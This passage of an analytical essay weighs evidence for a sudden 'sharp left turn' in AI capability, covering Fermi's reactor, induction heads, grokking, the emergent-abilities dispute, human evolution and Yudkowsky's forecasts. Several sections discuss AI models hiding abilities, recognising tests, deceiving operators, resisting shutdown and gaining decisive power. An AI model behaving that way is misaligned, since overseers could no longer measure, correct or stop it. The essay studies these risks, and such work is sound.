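| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |

The activity, A, climbs faster and faster, and it would be hard to tell from those numbers alone where the critical point was. But the physicists had a theory of how A should grow with the pile's effective radius, R. If k would be exactly 1 in an infinitely large pile of the material, A would grow in proportion to R², and R²/A would stay constant. In better material, R²/A would fall as the pile grew, reaching zero at the critical size. The measured values extrapolated to zero at about layer 56, and the team stopped at layer 57.

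Early extrapolations were less exact but erred on the safe side. A straight line through Fermi's values for layers 33 and 36 reaches zero at about layer 51, and the estimate rises as later layers are added. The estimates from before construction were further off. Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's official account, records that the pile went critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. The physicists knew from theory what to measure, and they used the measurements to correct their estimate of where the threshold was.

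On 2 December, Fermi's team withdrew the last control rod in stages. At one stage, according to Atomic Archive's *Assembly for the Test*, Fermi pointed to where on the chart the pen would level off, and a few minutes later it did. The reaction was easy to control even above the critical point. With every neutron-absorbing strip out of the pile, k was only about 1.0006, and the intensity doubled roughly once a minute, because a small share of the neutrons from fission emerge late. Putting any one of the strips back in was enough to stop the reaction.

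The example shows that a smooth increase can produce different kinds of results on either side of a threshold, and that people can see such a threshold coming and cross it slowly. Fermi could do this because he knew the critical value of k was 1 and had a reading that would reach zero at that point. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody has comparable knowledge about AI, so the analogy best supports their point about ignorance, but it gives no reason to think that a threshold is close.

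### Induction heads and grokking

The pile's neutron count rose visibly as the pile approached the threshold, but a neural network can develop an ability while the loss, the measure developers watch most closely, hardly changes.

Language models use components called attention heads to draw on earlier text. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever followed it there. If a story has mentioned Captain Oduya once, an induction head helps the model predict "Oduya" the next time "Captain" appears. This is a simple form of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its input without further training.

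Olsson and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found that these heads form within a short window of training. The loss curve has a small bump there and flattens out steadily everywhere else. Even a small bump is unusual, because the loss is an average over many thousands of tokens, the pieces into which a model divides text. They expect the appearance of arithmetic, for instance, to have a microscopic effect on the curve. If an ability matters for one token in 10,000 and lowers the loss on those tokens by 2, which is a big improvement, the average loss falls by only 0.0002.

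On text that calls for the new ability, the change can be very large. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) used copies of the Pythia models, a public family of language models, saved at different points in training to measure how much better they predicted a random sequence when it appeared a second time. After about 1.07 billion tokens of training, repetition lowered the loss by 0.022. At the next saved copy, after about 2.1 billion, it lowered the loss by 9.7, which corresponds to making the right token about 16,000 times more probable. Howe is an independent researcher and the models are very small, but the abrupt change agrees with what Olsson and colleagues had found.

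Grokking is a different kind of delayed jump, which researchers have mostly studied in small networks with artificial tasks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a network on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. Such a network first memorizes its training examples and does badly on others, but much later in training it quickly becomes nearly perfect on those as well.

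Nanda and colleagues worked out the trained network's method, which relies on trigonometric identities and a few key frequencies. They then measured how well the network did with only those frequencies, and how badly it did without them, at points throughout training. Both had increased steadily during the long plateau. The sudden jump came after the network had built its general method, while it was removing the memorized answers.

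In this case a gradual change underlay the abrupt one, but Nanda and colleagues could measure it only because they had reverse-engineered the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, describes this as the usual procedure. Researchers analyze a completed mechanism, derive a measure of progress from it, and apply that measure to earlier stages. But a developer who wants a warning needs the measure before the mechanism is complete.

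### The dispute over emergent abilities

Induction heads and grokking are jumps during the training of one network. The better-known dispute is about emergent abilities, which are jumps between smaller and larger models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of examples. GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) could hardly add three-digit numbers, and models in another family, LaMDA, needed 68 billion. On a general-knowledge test covering 57 subjects, models with around 10 billion parameters scored no better than guessing, and those with 70 to 280 billion did substantially better.

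One of their cases shows that a flat curve can be misleading. On Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given a single example. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause, and proposed trying a different design. Later, PaLM succeeded with 540 billion parameters and no major change of design.

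Wei and colleagues knew that scoring could create some of these jumps. If a test gives credit only for a perfect answer, getting more of the answer right doesn't raise the score. On six of the tasks, they found that loss on the right answers was already falling while the scores were still near chance. But they also saw jumps on multiple-choice tasks, which don't require long answers, so they considered scoring at best part of the explanation.

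Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that scoring might explain much more. They used the same arithmetic as the 20-step task, with tokens in place of steps. If a model's accuracy on each token rises from 50 to 90 percent, its success rate on five-token answers rises from 3 to 59 percent. The average number of wrong tokens per answer falls from 2.5 to 0.5, in direct proportion to the error rate.

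"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports arithmetic tests on four models from the GPT-3 family. Counting wrong tokens instead of perfect answers made the sudden improvement smooth. Keeping the strict scoring but using many more test questions showed that the small models did better than chance. The extra questions were needed because a model that succeeds once in 200 attempts will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions.

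Multiple-choice tests create jumps differently, because a model gets full credit as soon as the right option becomes its most probable one. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's answers by the probability it had put on the right option, the jumps they examined disappeared. They found that perfect-match and multiple-choice scoring accounted for more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities that researchers had claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. They also deliberately made smooth improvement look like a jump in networks that compress and rebuild images, by counting only the images whose error fell below a cutoff.

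Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, presented this as perhaps a reason to stop worrying about unpredictable abilities. But the paper says only that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and it expressly does not claim that models cannot have real ones.

Strict scoring is sometimes the right choice. Someone who knows four digits of a five-digit code still cannot open the lock, and an AI that gets through most of an attack before failing may do no lasting damage. Schaeffer and colleagues show that the outcome can change sharply without a matching jump inside the model, but the sharp change is still real if what matters is whether a dangerous plan succeeds.

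In a later reply, described in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Du and colleagues reported that some abilities appear once a model's loss falls below a threshold, even when performance is scored continuously. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) relays another explanation, in which apparent jumps come only from larger models getting predictably better at using the examples in a prompt and following its instructions. That may be right for many tasks, but it leaves open whether in-context learning itself improves gradually, and at least one component of it forms abruptly.

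Random variation between training runs can also contribute to an abrupt change. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times from different random starting points. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and those that had not. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced strict scoring with a continuous measure of error.

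A company that trains its largest model once gets one draw from such a distribution. That model may by chance lack an ability that an identical run would have produced, and the company's next model may then appear to have made a leap. Zhao and colleagues also found that success suddenly became possible at a minimum model size, but its probability then rose slowly, and most models succeeded only at a much larger size.

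*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes inside a model when it gains an ability, using Pythia models of five sizes with ten training runs per size. The probability that a model gave to the right next token stayed very small, then jumped between one saved copy and the next. Probability is a continuous measure, so strict scoring cannot be the cause of the jump. Inserting the later copy's attention patterns for 16 heads into the earlier copy recovered most of the improvement. Larger models learned the patterns sooner and more reliably, so comparing only finished models would make an ability seem to switch on at a certain size.

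The models were saved only every 1,000 training steps for most of the run, so a change that looks abrupt could have happened gradually over several hundred steps. The largest model had 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests checking whether a claimed jump survives a change of metric, test questions and prompt, and whether there is evidence of a mechanism behind it. The jumps that Baherwani and colleagues found hold up well across metrics and have good evidence of a mechanism, so it is hard to argue that all emergence is a product of scoring. Results from simple copying tasks are weak evidence about whether dangerous abilities would arise in the same way.

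### Whether a smooth line can warn of a jump

A 2022 online discussion connected this dispute to the sharp left turn before Schaeffer and colleagues published their paper. The AI safety researchers Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda pointed to seven BIG-Bench tasks on which accuracy had risen suddenly at a certain model size, but the log-likelihood of the right answer (the logarithm of the probability the model gives it) had risen smoothly. They took this as evidence that researchers could predict sudden changes in behavior, such as seeking power, before models were capable of the new behavior.

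The writer Gwern asked which point on each smooth line was supposed to let anyone predict the jump. The lines for these seven tasks were smooth, but so was the overall loss, and the post did not show the lines for tasks on which accuracy had stayed flat. If those were smooth as well, nobody could tell from a smooth line whether a jump was coming. Gwern also mentioned a BIG-Bench task on which models of every size had scored at chance until researchers prompted them to reason in writing. Scores then climbed from about 45 to nearly 100 percent as models got larger, so even a flat line can result from the prompt.

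Paul Christiano, who then led the Alignment Research Center, replied that anyone making a prediction would need to know, in addition to the line, what counted as success, how long the answers were and how much the model's probabilities varied from question to question. If the probability of the right answer keeps rising, accuracy should increase sharply once that rise is large compared with the variation. If an answer takes several steps, accuracy should increase sharply when each step becomes reliable enough. He proposed that someone who had not seen the large models' scores try to predict them from the small models, and he expected that person to succeed.

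Gwern objected that Christiano had assumed the underlying change was smooth, and cited induction heads as a known case of an abrupt change inside a model with little visible effect on the loss. Christiano answered that loss and accuracy improve together on text where induction heads matter. An abrupt internal change can disappear in the average over all text, but the BIG-Bench lines were for log-likelihood and accuracy on the same questions, so he thought these particular jumps came from the scoring.

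Schaeffer and colleagues' later findings on GPT-3's arithmetic closely fit Christiano's account. His test also has some support from Ruan and colleagues, who predicted several emergent abilities from small models. But Gwern was right that smoothness alone is not enough to predict when a change will happen, and Baherwani and colleagues have since found tasks on which the probability of the right answer also jumps. Perez conceded part of this in the discussion, clarifying that he thought one could predict whether a behavior would appear, by checking whether its probability was rising, but not exactly when.

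Even that may be too hopeful for the behaviors he had in mind. Another participant asked which log-likelihood to plot for an AI that hides its abilities or hacks the firmware of its own chips. Perez suggested asking models directly about such behavior, or measuring it in ordinary use. Someone also pointed out that larger models get better at producing coherent behavior of every kind, so the probability of a coherent harmful act could rise even if the model were no more inclined to harm. Nanda expected sudden internal changes to matter a lot, but was unsure whether something as sophisticated as deception would depend on one mechanism or many. Christiano guessed that deception would develop more smoothly than the BIG-Bench tasks, since combinations of many abilities tend to change more gradually than their parts.

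### What it would take to foresee a threshold

To forecast a threshold, a researcher needs to find a quantity that changes before the outcome does, know the value at which the outcome changes, and estimate how fast the quantity is approaching that value. Howe had all three for induction heads, which were already known to form after a head that attends to the previous token. Howe trained 30 small models that differed only in their random starting points and recorded when this precursor passed a set level. This typically happened 975 training steps before the ability appeared, or about 15 percent of the run. An alarm based on the loss was equally good at predicting the order in which the models would gain the ability, but it typically gave only 50 steps' warning, when the change was practically under way.

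Howe then fixed the rule in advance and tested it on new models. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in all ten runs with a wider model, and in nine out of ten with a different artificial language. But when Howe designed a language in which the precursor was useful in itself, and trained models that could not learn induction, the rule gave a false alarm in all ten runs. Combining two signals avoided the false alarms. Changing the training settings changed the length of the warning by more than a factor of two. Even in a toy model with a thoroughly studied mechanism, the warning sign needed a lot of correction before it could be trusted.

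Other methods don't require knowing the mechanism. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil, which measures success rates too small for an ordinary test to detect. It also describes work by Snell and colleagues, who give smaller models extra training on a task so that the jump comes at a smaller size. Both methods could be useful for tasks such as a long cyberattack, which testers can divide into steps and score.

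Capability tests are much less suited to measuring whether a model can deceive its operators or resist shutdown. A tester can score these abilities only if the model shows them during the test, and it may not show them because it lacks them, because it isn't disposed to use them, or because it recognizes the test. A low success rate today may also be a poor guide to how the same model will perform after a few more weeks of training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that further training after the main run often brings out abilities a model already had, so models trained with similar computing power differ widely in what they can do.

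Developers may therefore be able to predict dangerous abilities that consist of steps they can name and test. None of these studies identifies a precursor or a critical value for deception or resistance to shutdown. Christiano may be right that such behavior will develop gradually, but nobody has yet found a measurement that would show it happening.

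## Human evolution as evidence for a threshold

Toy networks and a pile of uranium show only that gradual changes sometimes have abrupt results. To argue that intelligence behaves this way, proponents of a sharp left turn cite human evolution, the only known case in which general intelligence developed.

### The argument from chimpanzees

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that human brains differ from chimpanzee brains mainly in being three or four times larger. Both have the same main parts, and humans have no extra module for engineering, though the wiring differs somewhat and the human prefrontal cortex is more developed. Our ancestors' brains reached that size in small steps, yet humans have been to the moon and chimpanzees have not. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that slightly bigger and better versions of the same brain can produce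 an enormous gap in ability, and they think the same can probably happen with AI.

Soares also claims in his 2022 post that if someone had plotted the highest speed, altitude and cargo that any animal could manage in the air, each curve would have kinked sharply when humans began to build flying machines. In the replies he usually gets, some people say that natural selection was not a very intelligent optimizer, or that humans were not so far above the evolutionary trend. Others say that humans pulled ahead by inventing culture, and that nothing embedded in an existing culture can do the same.

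The kink is real, but its timing fits poorly with an argument about brains. *Homo sapiens* appeared around 300,000 years ago, and nobody rode in a balloon until 1783. Someone tracking airspeed and altitude would have seen no change when the human brain evolved, and a huge kink long after it had reached its present size. Those measures depend on what people can do with everything their predecessors learned, which is very different from what one person can work out alone.

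### Brains and culture

The biology supports the claim that human brains are mostly larger versions of a common primate design. Humans have the largest brain of any primate, and neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel's *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009) reports that it has about 86 billion neurons, roughly what one would expect of a primate brain of its size. She later estimated that chimpanzees have about 28 billion. Primates pack neurons more efficiently than rodents do. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times larger, while a primate brain with ten times as many is only about 11 times larger.

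Brain growth was also gradual. Thomas Püschel, Chris Venditti and colleagues found that brains grew steadily within each human species over millions of years, according to SciTechDaily, whereas researchers had thought that brain size jumped from one species to the next. Luntz (2024), in *Human Brains Grew Steadily Over Millions Of Years*, suggests that the lines between species may be drawn more for convenience than to mark sharp changes in intelligence. But brain size is only one input to intelligence, so the finding doesn't rule out an abrupt change in how those brains worked.

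To find out what the larger brain does for an individual, Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half (*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, 2007). The physical tests involved finding hidden rewards, comparing quantities and choosing tools. The social tests involved copying a solution, following a pointing hand or a gaze, and understanding what someone was trying to do. Children and chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical tests, but on the social tests the children got about 74 percent right and the apes between 33 and 36 percent.

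The children were ahead mainly at learning from other people. If humans were simply more intelligent in general from the start, the children should have been ahead on both kinds of task. The comparison is imperfect, because a child of two and a half has most of its mental development to come, and the testers were human, which may have made the social tasks harder for apes. But it suggests that a human's advantage in physics or engineering depends heavily on years of being taught.

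Teaching matters more if each generation can improve on what it learned, a process researchers call cumulative culture. In 2012, Lewis Dean, Rachel Kendal and colleagues tested for it by giving groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box. The box had three stages, each building on the last and giving a better reward. Only one of 33 chimpanzees reached the last stage, but several groups of children had at least two members who did. The successful children had copied each other, explained the steps and shared their rewards.

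### Pope's objection

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope attributes the whole of the sharp jump in human capabilities to culture. In most species, he argues, everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Only its genes carry over, and natural selection changes those very slowly. Human culture let people pass on some of what they learned.

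Pope estimates how much difference this made. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, one person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time that natural selection makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn entered the culture, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. The estimate treats a brain update and a generation of natural selection as equivalent, which nobody can really justify, but if it were a thousand times too high, culture would still be 100 times faster.

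On Pope's account, the abilities of individual brains improved smoothly throughout human evolution. For most of that time the improvement made little difference, because what individuals learned was lost when they died. Human capabilities jumped once culture passed this learning on to later generations, and the jump was so large because so much learning had been lost under natural selection alone.

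AI developers don't waste learning on anything like that scale. They put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep the result. Pope argues that to recreate the human situation, a developer would have to give an inner learning process billions of times more computing power than the outer process that shapes it, then repeatedly delete what the inner process had learned. Model-agnostic meta-learning, a milder two-level method, used 10 to 40 times more computing power in its inner loop than in its outer loop, and later work got about the same performance with almost no inner-loop computing.

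Developers do discard some earlier work, because they train each new model from scratch. But each leading model uses far more computing power than the last. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier ones together would have used only about 11 percent as much as the newest. Recovering that work would be useful, but it would not give developers a billion times more computing power than they already use.

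Pope still thinks AI could take off quickly. AI systems could speed up the research that improves them, or run their own experiments to collect new training data much faster than human scientists do. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the human case and easier to study in advance. His objection is therefore to using evolution as evidence, and it doesn't affect other arguments for rapid progress.

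### Whether culture explains enough

Pope's explanation fits the late kink in airspeed and the tests on children. It explains less fully how culture began, because what other animals learned was never entirely lost when they died. Young chimpanzees learn to use tools by watching their mothers, and many songbirds learn their songs from adults. Something must have changed for human learning to accumulate across generations when theirs did not.

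A simple calculation shows how small that change could have been. Suppose each generation adds 5 percent to the knowledge it inherited and passes on a fraction r of the total. Knowledge then changes each generation by a factor of

1.05 × r

If r is 94 percent, the stock of knowledge shrinks by about 1.3 percent a generation and eventually dwindles to almost nothing. If r is 97 percent, it grows by about 1.9 percent a generation, and after 1,000 generations, or about 25,000 years, it is roughly 90 million times larger. These numbers are invented, and real knowledge does not grow so evenly, but the example shows how brains could improve smoothly, as Pope says, and still cross a threshold of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

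Human culture may have taken off because of language, better teaching, or several changes at once. Pope's conclusion depends on knowing the mechanism and knowing that it is absent from AI development. If people came to retain more simply by getting gradually better at copying, AI developers have little left to gain from better copying, because a computer can copy a trained model perfectly. If culture took off because of a particular invention, such as a language able to express almost anything, there might be other inventions like it that AI still lacks.

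Richer communication may also have been possible long before it evolved. *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, an essay on how suddenly AI might improve, asks whether other species lack the beginnings of culture because of an evolutionary oversight, or because those beginnings are of little use until an animal is close to human in other ways. An oversight would be reassuring, because AI developers look for useful abilities on purpose and so should find the early, modest versions that natural selection missed. If the beginnings of culture are of little use on their own, deliberate search doesn't help much, and developers could run into the same sudden change.

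*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, a response to Paul Christiano's essay on takeoff speeds, summarizes an argument he rejected, that our ancestors were once no more capable than chimpanzees and that within a geologically short time humans had language, science and control of much of the planet. Christiano drew a reassuring conclusion instead, arguing that natural selection was not optimizing for the ability to build a civilization. His point is fair where developers can see and measure the ability they want. But the essay on chimpanzees also raises the possibility that developers search less effectively than evolution. They might then accumulate a great deal of computing power before somebody has an essential idea, and get a larger jump when somebody does.

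Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects to the claim that evolution provides no evidence at all. He argues that if civilization had taken millions of years to develop through steady gains, people would surely have counted that as a reason to expect gradual progress in AI. The actual history must therefore count at least slightly the other way.

Soares infers from the human break that some general property of learning processes causes sharp turns. Pope replied that the break was nearly certain whether or not such a property exists, because the loss of earlier generations' learning is enough to explain it. If so, the break isn't evidence for or against the property.

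Soares and Pope could settle this by agreeing on how likely culture alone was to produce the human break. Suppose someone initially gives Soares's general property a 20 percent chance of existing, and thinks the break was certain if it does. If culture alone had an 80 percent chance of producing the break, the human case raises the property's probability to only about 24 percent. If culture alone had a 20 percent chance, the probability rises to about 56 percent. Pope is right that a good alternative explanation removes most of the evidence, but his claim of "no evidence" requires more certainty about human prehistory than anybody has.

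Mowshowitz also questions how different AI's situation is, arguing that AI systems that contribute to AI research are doing much the same as humans who worked out how to train other humans. Farming societies lasted for millennia, industrial ones for centuries and the information age for decades, so a move to vast superintelligence within a few years would seem sharp enough to him. That is a reasonable point about how sharp a turn has to be to matter, but it doesn't establish that AI research will accelerate itself enough to cause one.

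### Autonomous learning

Soares and Bensinger answered the appeal to culture in another 2022 essay, *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* They recall that the economist Robin Hanson used to argue, roughly, that humanity's power lies in its culture, so a superintelligence could not outstrip the rest of humanity. Their counterexample is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself and surpassed the skill people had built up over centuries.

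AlphaZero shows that a machine can surpass human culture without starting from it. But it had a kind of reliable feedback that scientists lack, because the rules of chess determine exactly who has won each game. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) centers his reply to Pope on this difference.

Byrnes calls what AlphaZero does autonomous learning, in which a system improves by running for longer, without anyone giving it new training data. People can do this too. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics. Byrnes breaks the process into generating ideas, selecting the good ones and accumulating them, so that new ideas build on them.

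He thinks Pope concentrates on how well ideas pass from one mind to another. Language models resemble humans in that respect because they take in huge amounts of human knowledge, so Pope expects no further large change. But a system that generates and transmits ideas also needs to select among them, or it can go on producing plausible nonsense, and it needs to keep the results, or it has to start again each time.

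AI systems already have excellent selection in some fields. A proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs, can determine with certainty whether a model's proof is valid, and tests can do something similar for code. But human mathematicians built their subject without proof assistants, because they could judge whether an idea was plausible and fitted with the rest of what they knew. Byrnes calls this ability discernment. It improves with practice, and people also use it in law, business and military strategy, where no program can check the answer.

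Byrnes grants some truth to the objection that these are exactly the fields in which people have made little progress. Experiments matter a great deal, but he points out that researchers have to decide which ones to run and what the results mean, and some make far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement. He therefore rejects Pope's suggestion that the amount of new data an AI gathers would limit how far it could get beyond human knowledge.

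Byrnes accepted that language models had some discernment, since a chatbot could often recognize a bad idea, but he thought they could not yet select and accumulate ideas in an open-ended way. A person who notices a mistake can drop the belief for good, and a scientific field can correct its textbooks. A model could keep a correction within one conversation, but its permanent knowledge changed only when developers trained it again. The retention rate r in the calculation above could therefore be very high for the AI industry, which keeps its data, code and models, and close to zero for what a model works out while people are using it.

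Byrnes observed that no AI had yet proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture on its own. OpenAI's models have since begun to answer open mathematics problems. But mathematics is the field where reliable checking is easiest, so these successes don't settle whether models can build up knowledge in fields without reliable checking.

### The story of Ev

Byrnes agrees with Pope that natural selection is a poor model for AI training, and proposes a fictional replacement. Ev is a powerful but not all-knowing designer who creates humans 100,000 years ago, with the bodies and brains they really had at the time. She wants them to spread their genes, so she gives them a learning algorithm and innate drives, such as a taste for sugar and an aversion to pain. She tests a few groups in Africa, fixes some problems, and leaves them alone until 2025.

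Ev represents AI programmers, human learning within a lifetime represents AI training, and the 100,000 years represent the time in which AI systems find things out without close supervision. Ev doesn't change the human design while she is away, and Byrnes assumes that evolution changes nothing important either. Yet she returns to find cities, video games, birth control, and drugs that people take to alter the hunger she gave them. None of the many other species she made ever changed its surroundings so quickly or so wildly.

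This removes a weakness in Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the argument. They compare chimpanzees with humans, so part of the gap must come from better brains, and nobody knows how much. In the story of Ev, the brains stay the same, and people still bring about an enormous change by selecting and accumulating ideas. Pope could say that Ev has merely watched culture start once. Byrnes answers that the process hasn't stopped, and that Ev would be even more surprised if she came back in another 100,000 years.

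The story is much weaker evidence about speed. If Ev had looked in halfway through, she would have found people with stone tools and fire who lived by hunting and gathering. Farming began only about 12,000 years ago. Her humans had the abilities they needed to reach the moon, but it took them nearly the whole 100,000 years. AI systems work much faster than people and already have the results of that history, so they need not take nearly as long, but we can't infer from the human timetable how long they would take.

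Byrnes expects some future advance to give AI the full process in every field. He says it could arrive in a single training run with a better method, but he would bet on a more gradual change, perhaps over a couple of years, and he expects people to waste that time. A change spread over two years could look like a steeper slope instead of a jump on a pooled index such as Epoch AI's.

### Memory and other missing pieces

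Yudkowsky and Soares concede much of Pope's point in their supplement. Language and science may each have been a threshold for humans, but AI systems have had some knowledge of both from the start, so neither is guaranteed to be one for AI. They suggest that AI may instead be short of abilities that hominids already had. Their main examples are long-term memory and the ability to keep learning. A system that is strong in most respects could be held back by one weakness and improve abruptly when developers fix it.

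In the discussion under Pope's post, a commenter imagined an extreme case in which AI systems suddenly learned as efficiently as people do but kept their much larger memory for facts and their much longer training. If a token of text corresponds to one second of experience, 10 trillion tokens come to about 317,000 years. The commenter expected an extremely fast takeoff if anyone trained such a system. The example shows how much could depend on learning efficiency, but most of the abruptness comes from assuming that the improvement is sudden. If developers improve memory and learning a little at a time, and each version is useful enough to sell, abilities could grow gradually even if the eventual effect is just as large.

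Size alone seems unlikely to be the missing piece. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a model three or four times larger might be enough, though they allow that it might take a new architecture and a decade of research. They give figures of 1.5 billion parameters for GPT-2 and, on an unofficial estimate, about 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. That 1,200-fold increase took four years and equals between five and six chimpanzee-to-human enlargements in a row. Parameters are not neurons, and a threshold could still lie at some particular size. But if such enlargements usually caused a jump in capability like the human one, AI should have had one already.

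A commenter under Soares's post asked whether he would count raising a child as a real example of developing intelligence. A child resembles a language model more than early humans did in that it learns from an existing culture. Children take years to become capable adults. They sometimes acquire a skill quickly, but they don't become better than everyone around them at every subject at once. This comparison is also imperfect, since a child's brain stops growing and a child can't copy itself. Still, it doesn't support the idea that a learner with access to human culture must at some point take a sharp turn.

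Human evolution shows that gradual changes in brains can be followed by enormous changes in what a species can do, so it is hard to dismiss a threshold as impossible in principle. It is much weaker evidence that thresholds are likely, because it is a single case and the growth of culture explains so much of it. It is weaker still for AI systems that learn from human culture, because developers have already given them access to the best-understood cause of the human break. To apply the human case to these systems, proponents need to identify an ability that AI still lacks and give a reason to expect it to arrive all at once. Byrnes's open-ended accumulation is the best candidate so far, though Byrnes would bet against its arriving in a single step.

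## Where proponents place the threshold and how near current systems are

The threshold reply works only if AI has not yet crossed the generality threshold. Proponents have been describing that threshold for about 20 years, and some have specified an ability, a speed or a missing part that people can compare with the AI systems of late 2026.

### From village idiot to Einstein

Around 2006, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI might make a huge jump in intelligence after reaching a point of criticality. He recalled that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford had called power from splitting atoms "moonshine". In his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he said he expected an AI to become far smarter than anything else around within weeks or hours, and then to deliver technology that would take humans decades, probably including full-scale molecular nanotechnology.

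*Foom & Doom 1* describes the usual form of this scenario, in which a small team with very little computing power builds a system that improves itself and goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months.

The best-known marker from this period is a drawing in *My Childhood Role Model*, a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky on the site Read the Sequences. It places a mouse, a chimpanzee, a village idiot and Einstein close together near the left end of a line that extends far to the right. Yudkowsky calls the distance between the idiot and Einstein "tiny, in the space of brain designs", because their brains have the same parts and a chimpanzee couldn't tell the two men apart. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told him that Einstein should be far to the right.

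The drawing has no time axis and the essay gives no speed, so readers have disagreed about whether it predicted one. In 2025, Yudkowsky confirmed that by distance he meant the time AI would take to get from apparent idiot to apparent Einstein, and he agreed that he had underestimated it. He added that AI had arguably reached the idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, both from 2024, and he put the stretch at less than 7 percent of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. That is short by the standards of the field but much longer than weeks or hours.

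Some of his defenders think the drawing hasn't been tested yet. On their account, language models quickly reached a roughly human level because they learned to imitate human writing, then slowed down because good examples of expert thinking are scarce. They argue that a system with real general intelligence might still move quickly from idiot to Einstein. Anyone can observe how long AI takes to cover that range on a particular task, but under this defense the drawing can't be tested until a system has real general intelligence, which nobody knows how to detect.

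### The 2021 debate on a core of general intelligence

In September 2021 Yudkowsky debated the difficulty of alignment with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher. Their first conversation opened with the difference between deep and shallow ways of solving problems. By then, language models had become much more capable without redesigning themselves. In a later exchange, Ngo said that deep learning had turned out to provide powerful capabilities without recursive self-improvement.

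Yudkowsky thought events had gone further in his direction, and away from Hanson's, than he had argued, because so little design work was enough to produce systems that generalize. But he revised the sequence he expected. He thought fast gains could come from scale alone, well before any self-improvement, and found it more plausible that AI would spend a while at interesting levels short of superintelligence.

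Yudkowsky still held that there is a core of general intelligence, which a system can easily apply to a wide range of tasks once it has it. Ngo doubted that there was a sharp line between pattern-matching and general intelligence. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* argues that memorizing more and more patterns eventually requires a system to understand them at a higher level and infer some parts from others, so one shades gradually into the other. Yudkowsky accepted that there was a continuum, but replied that designs exactly like GPT's might still fail to reach human depth, just as earlier designs had got stuck on patterns that GPT could handle.

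Ngo also made a prediction. Programs had beaten people at chess, Go and StarCraft while remaining far from generally intelligent. He expected this to continue until after AI was superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many kinds of scientific research. Yudkowsky's comments in the margin of Ngo's document give some of his most concrete markers:

| Ability | When Yudkowsky expected it | Can anyone observe it in time? |
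|---|---|---|
| Passing restricted versions of the Turing test | Possibly before the world ends | Yes |
| Proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers | Possibly before the world ends | Yes |
| Designing nanomachinery that protein-built factories can make | Probably not before the world ends | Only if he is wrong |
| Passing an unrestricted Turing test | After the world ends | No |

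He called the Riemann hypothesis and the nanomachinery "legitimately different orders of problem", because only the nanomachinery offers a route to decisive power over the world. The unrestricted test would require an AI to pose as an AGI to another AGI, so nobody can run it until AGI exists.

AI has made substantial progress towards the mathematical marker. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released, many of them with proofs that a computer can check. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), they include a result about a region where the Riemann zeta function has no zeros. The Riemann hypothesis, which says where all the important zeros lie, is a far stronger claim. OpenAI also warned that results without computer-checked proofs could contain errors.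 A full proof of the hypothesis would not count against Yudkowsky, who had allowed for one in advance. But strong mathematics without world-ending engineering also fits Ngo's forecast.

Outsiders cannot observe the core itself. When Ngo said that Yudkowsky lacked a detailed explanation of it, Yudkowsky replied that he never sounded confident without a detailed picture. He declined to publish a correct list of what GPT-like systems lacked, saying the world would gain nothing from his winning a debate that way. Ngo accepted this and asked how they could make progress without spreading dangerous information. In a later exchange with Ngo, Yudkowsky granted that GPT-3 was some evidence for a more gradual view, which he associated with Dario Amodei and thought was close to Paul Christiano's.

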